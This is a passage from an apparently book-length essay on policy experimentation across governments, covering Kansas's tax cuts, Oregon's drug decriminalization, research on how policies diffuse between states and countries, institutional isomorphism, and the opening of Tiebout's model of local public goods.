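Wiseman and Owen conclude that the federal government should often design experiments itself or coordinate those of the states, as it did from the 1920s with trials of ways to stop soil erosion on farms. The federal government has also let states change their welfare rules in return for randomized evaluations, and China's central government tries out policies in selected places. But a state can also randomize by offering a new programme to some of its counties or families first, so better experiments do not necessarily require a stronger central government, though free-riding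 would still discourage states from running them.

### Kansas cuts its taxes

In 2012, Kansas made a tax cut big enough to notice. Governor Sam Brownback, a Republican, signed a law that cut the top rate of state income tax from 6.45% to 4.9% and stopped taxing the profits that many business owners report on their personal tax returns. He called his plan a "real live experiment" and promised that the cuts would bring growth and jobs.

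Officials soon saw that the state was short of money, as revenue fell by nearly $700 million in the first full budget year. Part of the fall came about because taxpayers across the country had taken investment profits early to avoid a federal tax rise in 2013, but the tax cuts clearly explain much of it. Growth was disappointing, but the tax cuts' effect on it was harder to judge. Brownback's supporters blamed low farm and oil prices and trouble in the aircraft industry, all of which did hurt Kansas.

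Later studies found little sign of the promised boom. *The Short-term Effects of the Kansas Income Tax Cuts on Employment Growth* (2018), by Tracy Turner and Brandon Blagg, found no gain in jobs. *The impact of state taxes on pass-through businesses* (2019), by Jason DeBacker and colleagues, studied the exemption for business owners and found that people responded overwhelmingly by avoiding tax, for example by relabelling income, and hardly at all by doing more business. The study could show this because it used individual taxpayers' records, which contain far more information than fifty state averages.

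By then the Republican-controlled legislature had repealed most of the cuts, overriding Brownback's veto in June 2017. Moderate Republicans and Democrats had gained seats in the 2016 elections, the state faced a large budget gap, and its supreme court had ruled that it was spending too little on schools. The repeal responded mostly to evidence about revenue, which a state that must balance its budget cannot ignore for long. A tax cut that failed to produce growth but paid for itself some other way might well have survived.

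In other states, opponents of tax cuts treated Kansas as proof that such cuts fail, while supporters blamed the results on the business exemption and the failure to reduce spending. More than twenty states cut their income tax rates after 2021, when many had budget surpluses, and several made further cuts depend on revenue growing first. These states may have learned this caution from Kansas, though legislators have reason to worry about deficits anyway.

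### Oregon decriminalizes drugs

In November 2020, about 58% of Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed cannabis tax money to treatment and other services. Decriminalization began in February 2021, but most of the money did not reach providers until well into 2022, so for more than a year the state was testing decriminalization without most of the planned funding for services.

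Oregon's opioid overdose deaths more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, and people were using drugs openly in central Portland. But it was hard to tell how much of this was due to the state's decriminalization of drug possession. Fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was spreading through the western states at about the time the law took effect, and the pandemic had disrupted services everywhere. Washington, the obvious neighbour for comparison, was of little use because its supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law in the same month that Oregon's change began.

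Studies disagreed about whether Oregon's drug decriminalization increased overdose deaths. *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2023) estimated that it caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, a 23% increase. *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose in Oregon and Washington* (Joshi et al., 2023) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states and found no evidence that the change in law was associated with more deaths in either. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob et al., 2024) found that the association between the law and deaths disappeared after accounting for when fentanyl reached each state's drug supply. This makes the last two studies more persuasive on overdoses, though none of the three can rule out a modest effect.

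The legislature voted to restore criminal penalties in March 2024, six months before Zoorob's paper appeared. Polls had turned against the measure, and a well-funded campaign was threatening to put a stricter law before the voters. So the reversal followed politics more than research on overdose deaths. That does not make it a mistake, since voters could see public drug use for themselves and object to it, whatever the law did to the number of deaths. But it left the state without a clear finding on how the law affected overdose deaths, which most of the argument had been about.

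No other state has copied Measure 110, and opponents of decriminalization elsewhere cite it as proof that the policy kills people, the claim the later research supports least. British Columbia, which had begun a three-year trial in January 2023, restored penalties for possessing drugs in public places in May 2024. Governments that looked to Oregon learned that decriminalization could be politically ruinous, but not how it would have worked with treatment in place from the first day, because Oregon never tried that.

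## How policies spread: learning, competition, imitation and pressure

No other state copied Oregon's drug law, but governments often copy one another's laws. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion for the influence of some governments' earlier choices on the later choices of others. A state can correct its own mistakes by copying a law that worked in a neighbouring state, but it may adopt another state's mistake if it copies a law because a richer neighbour has it or because the federal government will otherwise cut its road funds.

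### Four reasons to copy, and one map

Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) distinguishes four ways policies spread: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. In learning, policymakers adopt a policy after seeing that it succeeded elsewhere. In competition, they react to the economic effects of a neighbour's policy, as when a town council delays a smoking ban for fear that diners will drive to the next town. Imitation means copying another government in order to resemble it, whatever the policy does. Coercion is pressure from a more powerful government or a lender, such as the threat of lost highway money that led American states to raise their drinking ages.

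A map of when states adopted a policy can look the same whether the policy spread through learning, competition, imitation or pressure. Suppose a state starts a lottery and four neighbouring states have lotteries within six years. Their legislators may have seen how much money the first lottery raised, or wanted to stop residents from driving across the border to buy tickets. They may have wanted to keep up with a state they admired, or a national government may have rewarded states that found new revenue. The map would look the same even if the states had paid no attention to one another and each had thought of a lottery by itself because a recession had left it short of money.

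Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, argued that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. In their model, everyone knows how liberal or conservative a new policy is, but nobody knows how well it works until someone tries it. Governments that learn from one another's trials behaved very similarly to governments that learn only from their own.

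Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Each state chose repeatedly between a better and a worse policy. Researchers who looked only for clusters of states with the same policy could wrongly conclude that the states were learning from one another, even if each was learning only from its own experience.

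### Do states copy what succeeds?

The modern study of the subject began with Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969). Walker recorded when each state adopted each of 88 programmes and found that larger, richer states tended to act first, while others followed a leader in their own region. He thought that busy legislators, as a rule of thumb, copied a similar state that had already dealt with the problem. This saves time but requires little attention to results. Walker reported that ten states had copied a California law on retail prices, including two serious typographical errors.

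Researchers can test whether states copy successes in particular only if they know which policies succeeded. In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which the federal government helps states insure children in families that earn too much for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. States may set many of the programme's rules, and Volden followed changes in those rules from 1998 to 2001. He paired each state with every other state and asked whether the first had moved its rules towards those of the second. With fifty states, this gives 2,450 comparisons a year. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), who wrote a practical guide to the method, call each pair in each year a dyad-year.

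Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs and for those made by legislatures instead of administrative agencies. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, regardless of location.

However, Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence*, pointed out that the method can exaggerate copying by confusing it with convergence. If all states are gradually making their programmes more generous for their own reasons, each state that moves comes closer to those that moved before it, and the method may count this as copying. Volden's result could have the same problem if the successful states had also moved furthest in the common direction.

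### Smoking laws in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to separate the four mechanisms by using a different measure for each. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. They first analysed each mechanism separately.

| Mechanism | What they measured | Effect on a city's odds of adopting the law |
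|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in cities that already had the law | 49% higher for each additional 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law, compared with the city's own | 14% lower with three such neighbours of equal size |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the law | About three times as high |
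| Pressure | Whether the state had its own law on the subject | 26% lower |
| Pressure | Whether the state had forbidden local laws | 94% lower |

Pressure from tobacco companies stopped smoking rules from spreading. The companies were losing in city councils, so they lobbied state legislatures to take away cities' power to pass these rules. North Carolina passed such a law but gave local governments three months to act before it took effect. They adopted 89 new rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

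When Shipan and Volden analysed all the mechanisms together, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, mostly because cities that seemed to be following their nearest larger neighbour were also following many other cities in the state. The estimate for learning fell by only about a fifth. When they looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell again, by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This makes sense if cities imitate quickly but evidence that a law works stays useful for years. Larger cities appeared to learn more from others than small ones did, and to worry less about losing business to their neighbours.

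The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study. Shipan and Volden measured what they call the opportunity to learn, assuming that councils can learn more when more people nearby live under a law. They did not observe whether any city council had looked at evidence, or whether any particular city's law had worked. A national campaign that moved through a state city by city, like the networks Tyler and Gerken describe, would raise this measure even if no one learned anything about the law's effects.

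### Learning between countries

Countries are harder to compare because there are fewer of them and they differ more. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) called learning "a particularly elusive hypothesis" and tested it on cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries, again by comparing pairs. He found that right-wing governments responded more to whether similar cuts had lost other governments votes, and left-wing governments more to how the cuts had affected unemployment. Both were learning from abroad, but learning which reforms are safe at elections does not show a government whether they help the unemployed.

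Francisco Buera, Alexander Monge-Naranjo and Giorgio Primiceri studied 133 countries from 1950 to 2001 in *Learning the Wealth of Nations* (2011) to explain why so many moved from state direction of the economy towards free markets. In their model, policymakers start with a belief about which system brings faster growth and revise it each year based on growth at home and in neighbouring countries. The model fits most of the countries' choices, including how slowly they adopted market policies. It fits well partly because most countries keep the same policy from one year to the next, so a forecast of no change would usually be right.

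Their model also gives reason for caution about learning. They calculated that a shock as large as the Great Depression would cause some countries to return to state control of the economy, because policymakers would partly blame market policies for the collapse in growth. If the slump had some other cause, even countries that learned carefully from experience would all draw the wrong lesson at the same time.

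### Telling officials what works

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving information to some governments and not to others. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. They valued large studies more than small ones. In the other, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

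This is the clearest evidence that governments learn, because the mayors who received the information were chosen at random. The policy was also unusually easy to adopt, since a reminder letter costs little, brings in money and offends hardly any organized group.

Officials are choosier about policies that divide the parties. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Volden and three co-authors showed American municipal officials descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere.

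Even a government that runs its own trial may ignore the result. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run with a national organization that advises governments on behaviour. They found that the cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and that the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city was already sending. Keeping a change to an existing letter takes little extra work, whereas someone has to organize a new mailing every year.

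### Six hundred state laws

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, one of the broadest studies of how American state laws spread, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected 602 laws that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion to wills. They took 549 from an existing database and the other 53 from economists' studies of state policies.

They first asked which states adopt laws early. Unlike Walker, they found no evidence that larger or richer states did so more often after controlling for other characteristics. California was most often first or tied for first, but Connecticut was also among the leaders, and Texas and Florida were in the middle. The only reliable demographic predictor was the share of people living in cities.

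To study how laws spread, DellaVigna and Kim took each state without a given law and identified the geographically closest third of the other states, about 15 of them. They then measured whether those states had adopted the law more often than chance would predict. If 16 states have the law and five of them are among the 15 nearest, that is roughly what chance predicts, and the measure is close to 0. If ten are among the nearest, it is close to 1. They repeated this using similarity in population and economy, in presidential votes, and in which party controlled the state government.

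The table uses their estimates to show how much a state's odds of adopting a law in a given year increase when one measure rises from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers.

| Which other states have adopted the law | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby states | 43% | 17% | 32% | 23% | 52% |
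| States with similar populations and economies | 16% | 26% | 32% | 30% | 22% |
| States with similar presidential votes | 11% | 7% | 27% | 58% | 62% |
| States controlled by the same party | 13% | 26% | 19% | 49% | 90% |

DellaVigna and Kim conclude that proximity was the most consistent predictor of which states would adopt a law from the 1950s to the 1990s, although similarity of population and economy did at least as well in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2000, the best predictor has been politics, above all which party runs the state. In the 2010s, a state with a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year would have had about a 9% chance if states run by the same party had clearly favoured it.

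Differences in what voters in Republican and Democratic states want do not seem to explain much of the link between party control and the spread of policies. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' policy opinions and migration between states, using the 33 states with enough survey data, the estimate for party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55 on their original scale. The estimate for distance fell by more than half and that for presidential votes by almost a third. Politically similar states had also not become more alike in measures such as poverty or opioid deaths, as they should have if they had been responding to increasingly similar problems.

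They also examined 118 occasions since 1990 when one party gained full control of a state government. Over the next four years, the state's chance of adopting laws that leaned towards the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points a year, compared with laws that leaned the other way. Laws that leaned towards neither party were no more likely to pass. The same analysis of 141 changes of control between 1950 and 1989 found no effect. This is stronger evidence than the table that party control causes adoption, because it compares states before and after control changed.

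Public health laws show the same shift. States had followed their neighbours and states with similar populations, without regard to party, in adopting 28 vaccination requirements since 1980. But party control mattered a great deal when they adopted 76 measures against COVID-19, including mask rules and school closures.

Party may now influence which states legislators learn from, since a Republican legislator may trust evidence from Republican states more. But a legislator who looks only at those states misses half of the country's policy trials. When states adopt laws along party lines, the effects of each law are also harder to isolate, because states that pass one of a party's laws tend to pass its others too.

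### The Medicaid expansion

DellaVigna and Kim's main example is the expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to adults earning up to 138% of the federal poverty line. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could refuse the expansion. The offer was generous because the federal government would pay the whole cost of covering newly eligible people through 2016 and at least 90% afterwards.

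States that voted more heavily Republican adopted the Medicaid expansion later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to gain from it. If states had chosen according to need, those with the most uninsured poor adults should have been the most eager to accept it.

Large federal programmes had not always divided states in this way. When Congress created Medicaid in 1965, it offered to pay 50% to 83% of the cost, depending on the state, which was less than it offered later. Twenty-six states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and a state's political leaning did not predict when it joined. Counties' votes did not predict when they started food stamp programmes in the 1960s and 1970s either.

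Opponents of the expansion feared, among other things, that Washington would later pay less, and believed that the programme was a poor way to help. A state that rejects it for those reasons has not necessarily misread the evidence. But voters did not always agree with their legislators. Those in six Republican states (Idaho, Nebraska, Utah, Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota) approved the expansion in ballot measures between 2018 and 2022. This fits DellaVigna and Kim's conclusion that party control now influences which policies states adopt, apart from what voters want.

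The case is less informative about learning. Early adopters gave other states years of results on insurance coverage, hospital finances and state budgets, and some states joined later. DellaVigna and Kim show that party predicts the timing well, but they do not measure whether those results changed any legislature's mind.

### Whether effective laws spread further

DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of their findings describe patterns and do not establish causes. A state may follow its neighbours because it learned from them, because it has the same problems, or because the same lobbyist visited all of them. They did not have the texts of the laws or know how ideas had passed from state to state. They also did not know whether most of the 602 laws worked.

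They could judge effectiveness only for some of the laws that economists had studied. They called a law effective if the research found that it improved a desirable outcome, and ineffective if its effects were absent, harmful or mixed. Their sample for the 2000s and 2010s had 19 effective laws and 18 ineffective ones. Party control predicted which states adopted a law almost equally well for effective laws (an estimate of 0.59) and ineffective ones (0.62).

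This shows that partisanship affected effective laws too, but not whether those laws reached more states, or reached them sooner, than other laws did. That question matters most for judging whether federalism selects good policies. A fair test would also have to consider when the evidence arrived, since economists often evaluate a law after many states have passed it, too late to inform those states' legislators. Some of the 18 laws may also have had effects too small to detect with data from fifty states.

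Volden's study of children's insurance therefore remains better evidence that success helps a policy spread, but it covers one programme over four years. Conditions for learning were also unusually good, because every state was running a version of the same programme at the same time and results appeared within a few years.

### The missing repeals

States can correct errors by adopting what works elsewhere or by abandoning what has failed at home, but almost all of this research concerns adoption. The main database behind the 602 laws records the year each state adopted a law but not whether the state later repealed it. DellaVigna and Kim explain that repeals are rare. Their analysis drops a state once it adopts a law, just as Shipan and Volden's drops a city once it adopts a smoking restriction. A database of this kind would record Oregon's decriminalization of drugs but not its return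 to criminal penalties.

Shipan and Volden treat the rarity of repeals as a sign that smoking laws succeeded, and medical research supports that conclusion. But a useless law can also survive because nobody measures its effects, or because the few people who profit from it would fight to keep it, while everyone else has forgotten it. About half the laws whose effects DellaVigna and Kim could classify had no clear benefit. If states hardly ever repeal laws, most of those are probably still in force.

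States may also correct many mistakes in ways that a count of repeals would miss. A legislature can amend a law, stop funding it, let officials stop enforcing it, or replace it with a new one, which the database might record as another adoption. These data do not show how often any of this happens, so they cannot be used to judge how good American states are at getting rid of their failures.

Researchers can study how governments abandon policies much as they study how governments adopt them (Gilardi 2016). Adam suggests that reversals are a better sign of learning than geographic clusters of similar policies. In his simulation, the states that tended to switch back and forth between policies without a change of government were those that watched their neighbours. He gives three German examples. Some local governments privatized their utilities and later took them back, Bavaria's governing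 coalition introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them, and the state of Schleswig-Holstein withdrew from a national spelling reform in 1998, then adopted a similar one in 2006.

But the two state governments do not seem to have been learning from their neighbours' results. Voters in Schleswig-Holstein had rejected the spelling reform in a referendum, and Bavaria dropped its fees after more than a million people signed a petition against them. Reversals may be useful evidence in a simulation where politics never changes, but real governments have other reasons to reverse a policy.

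A failure in one state can also stop a policy from spreading, an effect that lists of adoptions mostly miss. California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998 and suffered soaring prices and blackouts in 2000 and 2001. Arkansas and New Mexico then repealed their own competition plans before they took effect, and most states that had not yet passed such laws lost interest. These states avoided California's crisis, but they may have drawn too broad a lesson from it. California had capped what utilities could charge households while leaving wholesale prices free to rise, and traders had manipulated the market, so its troubles were weak evidence of how a better-designed system would have worked.

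## Why separate governments make the same choices

After California's electricity crisis, some states turned away from electricity competition, although each was free to try a better design. Governments that are legally free to differ often choose the same policy, and comparing them then cannot show whether another policy would have worked better.

### Three pressures

Separate organizations often become more alike, a process that sociologists call isomorphism. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed it to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from whoever controls an organization's money or legal position. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since an organization that does not know what works can copy one that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to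 another.

*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison 2024) describes how DiMaggio and Powell had observed these pressures at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut WNET's funding, and the station's managers did not want to upset critics in Washington. Consultants advised them to replace many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, which made WNET look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell thought such consultants spread "a few organizational models throughout the land".

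Governments face the same pressures. A country that wants to join the European Union has to adopt existing EU law, and central bankers on different continents have often studied much the same economics.

Powell's (2023) lecture on *The Iron Cage Revisited* set out when to expect the three pressures to matter. If competition is fierce and organizations survive only by performing well, those in the same line of business will grow alike even without them. Where competition is weaker, organizations in a well-structured field may still grow alike if they share a regulator, if success is hard to recognize, or if one profession staffs them all. Governments meet these conditions unusually well because they rarely go out of business, their results are hard to judge, and lawyers and economists run much of their work. Powell also listed objections, including that the pressures can conflict, as when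 two professions disagree, and that the theory also needs to explain how organizations abandon practices.

### The newly found island

*World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997) argues that states take both their goals and their structure from worldwide models, rather than simply working out their own interests and choosing institutions to serve them. Scientists, professionals and bodies such as the United Nations develop and spread these models. Sociologists call this the world-polity thesis.

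Meyer and colleagues asked readers to imagine discovering a society on an unknown island. They thought readers could predict much of what would follow without knowing anything about the islanders' history or customs. A government with the usual ministries would soon form, and the United Nations would admit it. Economists would measure the island's output, and census officials would sort its people into standard categories. The island would acquire modern schools, hospitals and family law. Hardly anyone would propose colonizing it or question whether its people had souls, as Europeans once did elsewhere.

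Women's university enrolment rose rapidly almost everywhere at about the same time, even though one would expect large gaps between countries that differ in wealth and religion. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, wanted comparable enrolment figures, so they chose to report six years of primary school and two secondary stages of three years each. Many countries later organized their schools this way, generally without investigating whether it suited them or comparing it with alternatives.

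The thesis is hard to refute, however. Meyer and colleagues argue that even religious movements that reject modern world culture conform to it, because they still want mass schooling, organized health care and a nation of their own. Iran has ministries and a census like other states, but it also has a council of clerics and jurists that can veto laws and disqualify candidates. Whether Iran counts as similar or different depends on which of these features matters more.

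### What constitutions have in common

National constitutions are easier to compare because they are written down. *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism* (Law and Versteeg, 2011) records which of 60 provisions, 56 of them substantive rights, each country's constitution contained from 1946 to 2006.

| | 1946 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in the average constitution, out of 56 | 19 | 33 |
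| Rights that appear in more than 90% of constitutions | 0 | 9 |
| Constitutions with women's rights | 35% | 91% |
| Constitutions that expressly let courts strike down laws | 25% | 82% |
| Average similarity between two constitutions, from −1 to 1 | 0.377 | 0.352 |

The first four rows suggest that constitutions were converging, but the last row does not. Law and Versteeg measured similarity with a correlation, which is 1 when two constitutions contain exactly the same provisions and 0 when they share no more than expected by chance, given how many provisions each has. Two long lists of rights will overlap a good deal by chance, so the average correlation can fall while the number of shared rights rises.

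Law and Versteeg found that the world's constitutions were separating into two increasingly distinct groups, with the constitutions in each group growing more alike. One group is libertarian and concentrates on protecting people from the state, for example from arbitrary arrest. The other gives the state wide powers and duties, such as providing education and social security. A constitution's position between these two types and the number of rights it tends to include together account for about 90% of the variation in rights provisions.

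In *The Diffusion of Constitutional Rights* (2014), Benedikt Goderis and Mila Versteeg used 188 constitutions from the same period to study whose choices countries followed. A country's constitution tended to resemble those of its former colonizer and of countries with the same legal tradition, religion or main aid donor. The influence was strongest when a country wrote its first constitution. Many former British colonies, for example, received a ready-made bill of rights from London at independence. In a separate study, Law found that the standard language of international human rights documents is most common in the constitutions of developing countries, countries in political transition and those most exposed to the international community, much as Meyer and colleagues would predict.

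Countries do not all copy a single leader, though. Law and Versteeg (2012), in *The Declining Influence of the United States Constitution*, found that other countries had become less and less likely to model their constitutions on the American one. Constitutions also still vary considerably. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *How many rights is enough?* lists 116 rights that constitutions have included at some time. Brunei's constitution has two of them and Bolivia's has 88. Jung (2014), in *Economic and Social Rights in National Constitutions*, found that the treatment of economic and social rights differs by region and legal tradition, and expected these differences to last.

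Constitutions also make governments look more alike than they are. Those of Luxembourg and North Korea both guarantee work, rest, free schooling and private property. Law and Versteeg found that countries with worse human rights records tend to list more rights in their constitutions, even after allowing for national wealth.

### Copying the look

Meyer and colleagues expected this gap between form and practice, which they called decoupling. Their imagined islanders would find it easier to create a ministry of education than to build schools, and would respond to a failed plan by writing another.

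South Sudan is about the closest recent case to the island. It became independent on 9 July 2011 and joined the United Nations five days later, with ministries, a central bank, a statistics bureau and a constitution that included a bill of rights. Civil war began in December 2013.

Governments sometimes copy an institution's appearance without its function, which the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call isomorphic mimicry. They borrowed the idea from biology, where some harmless snakes have evolved the coloured bands of venomous ones. *Looking Like a State* (2013) argues that international aid encourages this copying. A donor can easily check that a country has passed a modern procurement law, but finding out whether officials obey it when they buy things is much harder. A government can therefore earn money and approval by passing the law, while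 an official who tries an unfamiliar solution to a local problem looks like a risk. Global Integrity, an organization that rates countries' safeguards against corruption, once gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws nearly full marks but their enforcement a far lower score.

Mimicry also distorts policy comparisons. Suppose twenty countries set up the same kind of anti-corruption agency, but only five let the agency prosecute anyone, and the laws don't show which five. A researcher who compares all twenty with countries that have no agency may find little difference and conclude that such agencies do not work, even though only five countries have really tried the idea.

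### March 2020

A government can easily copy another country's constitution if it can ignore it, but closing every school in the country is expensive and hard to fake. Governments still closed their schools at almost the same time at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Italy did so in the first week of March 2020, and France, Spain, most of Germany, Denmark, Norway and Britain had followed by 20 March.

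Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied how OECD countries, most of them rich, adopted measures against COVID-19 (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). About four in five adopted the same measures within two weeks in March, although they differed in the age and density of their populations and in how far the virus had spread. What other countries had already done strongly influenced when a government acted. Stronger democracies acted more slowly but were more sensitive to other countries' decisions.

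Some of this copying may have been sensible. The virus reached these countries within weeks of one another, and ministers had seen what was happening in the hospitals of northern Italy. A government that waits for its own evidence in an epidemic may get it too late. But nobody yet had good evidence about which measures worked best, so governments were copying decisions whose results were unknown.

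Sweden was the best-known dissenter. It banned large gatherings and moved older pupils to distance learning, but it kept schools open for children under 16 and relied mostly on advice instead of stay-at-home orders. In 2020 its death rate from COVID-19 was roughly ten times Norway's. By many estimates, however, Sweden's excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. With so few dissenting countries, it is difficult to separate the effect of the policy from accidents such as the return of many Stockholm residents from ski holidays in the Alps just as the virus was spreading there.

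Countries that made the same choice still produced some information. In *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022) estimated the effects of measures such as school closures in 40 countries during the first wave of COVID-19. The measures were more effective in some countries, such as Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland, than in others, such as Singapore, South Africa and France. Such comparisons help a government judge how well a measure used in one country would work in another, but governments can learn much less from them about policies that hardly anyone tried.

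### When everyone may be right

Governments may also make the same choice because it works. In December 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make drivers wear seat belts. Deaths fell, the other Australian states soon passed similar laws, and much of the world eventually did the same. This uniformity leaves researchers with less to compare, but it is better than having some countries abandon seat belts.

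Law and Versteeg cite an argument by the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein that the more states have adopted a practice, the more likely it is to be the right one. This holds only if the states judged the practice for themselves. Suppose each government has a little evidence of its own about a new policy. The first two have favourable evidence and adopt the policy. The third has unfavourable evidence, but concludes that the first two governments' evidence outweighs its own, and adopts the policy too. Every later government faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so two hundred adoptions may rest on the evidence of two governments. Economists call this an information cascade.

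Timing helps distinguish the two cases. Other governments could see the results of Victoria's law before they copied it, but governments that adopted UNESCO's school stages generally had no results to look at.

### Hanson's argument about culture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks cultures, as well as policies, have lost variety. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he starts from the idea that humans owe their success as a species largely to cultural evolution, in which groups with useful habits grow or are imitated and groups with harmful ones shrink. People within a culture can try different tools or business methods and copy the best. But they share certain norms, such as what earns respect or when to marry, and these can improve only if whole cultures compete.

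For most of history there were many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war regularly destroyed the weaker ones. Over the last few centuries these cultures merged into nations, and Hanson argues that educated people in most nations now share much of a single world culture. Peace and wealth also allow a culture to keep harmful norms for a long time. He compares cultures to firms, whose internal cultures often decay with age. The economy copes because new firms replace failing ones, but there is almost nothing to replace the few large cultures that remain. Hanson's main example of a harmful norm is low fertility. More than half of all countries, with widely differing governments, now have too few births to keep their populations from eventually shrinking without immigration.

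The best reply is that governments do not have to wait for a culture to die before they learn from its mistakes. Waiting for cultures to die was also a slow way to test institutions and, as Vanberg and Kerber's point about survival implies, an unreliable one. Victoria's neighbours needed only a few years of accident figures to learn from its example. Cultural similarity can even make learning easier, because results are easier to compare between countries that are otherwise alike. Law and Versteeg's finding that constitutions fall into two diverging groups also suggests that the world has not merged as completely as Hanson fears.

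This reply works for seat belts because almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better. It is weaker where the shared norm determines what counts as success. A country that prizes long education and demanding careers may not see small families as a mistake, and neither will neighbours with the same values. Hanson judges a norm by whether it helps a culture survive and grow, but people may reasonably prefer a smaller population living in a way they value.

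### How many trials the world is running

Nobody has measured how many independent trials the world's two hundred or so states provide, and the number must differ by subject. Countries organize health insurance, pensions and drug laws in enough ways to allow many comparisons. Their constitutional rights come closer to two main designs with local variations. In March 2020 most rich countries responded to Covid-19 with much the same policy, except Sweden and a few others. There are hardly any alternatives left to compare on some basic matters, such as whether a country should be a sovereign state, pursue economic growth and send all its children to school.

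Because separate governments often make the same choices, a single ruler would destroy less variety than the number of states suggests. But counting only the policies in force misses those that governments could still choose. When its neighbours closed their schools, Sweden could keep its own open without anyone's permission, which it would have needed under a ruler who could veto every territory's policies.

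## Moving away and comparing: how pressure reaches a government

Sweden was free to keep its schools open in 2020, but freedom to differ does not by itself push a government to look for better policies. Pressure may come from residents who leave, or from voters who notice that a neighbouring government is doing better. Most economic thinking about leaving goes back to *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), an article on American towns.

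### Tiebout's towns

Tiebout was responding to a problem that the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had set out. Many people can enjoy a public good, such as a street lamp, at the same time, so each has a reason to understate what it is worth to them. Suppose a lamp costs $900 and three neighbours each value it at $500. The lamp is worth buying, but if the council charges each neighbour whatever they say it is worth to them, each will name a low figure and hope that the others pay. If each says $100, the council will wrongly conclude that the lamp is not worth buying. Samuelson and Musgrave concluded that no market could settle how much to spend on such goods.

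Tiebout accepted this for national spending but pointed out that towns provide much of what people get from government, including police, schools and parks. A family that moves to a town for its schools has to pay that town's taxes, so its choice of town reveals what it wants. His model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and will move to whichever town suits them best.
2. They know every town's taxes and services.
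3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not limit where people live. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.
6. Each set of services has an ideal town size, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something in the town is fixed. His example is a 500-yard beach that suits 13,000 residents.
7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them.

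Three imaginary towns show how this works. Dale charges each household $1,000 a year and provides only the basics. Elton charges $3,000 and has parks and a pool. Ford charges $8,000 and has parks, a pool and excellent schools. The table shows how much each kind of household is willing to pay for each town's services, minus the tax.

| Household | Dale | Elton | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired couple | $1,000 | $500 | −$3,000 |
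| Worker without children | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Family with children | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

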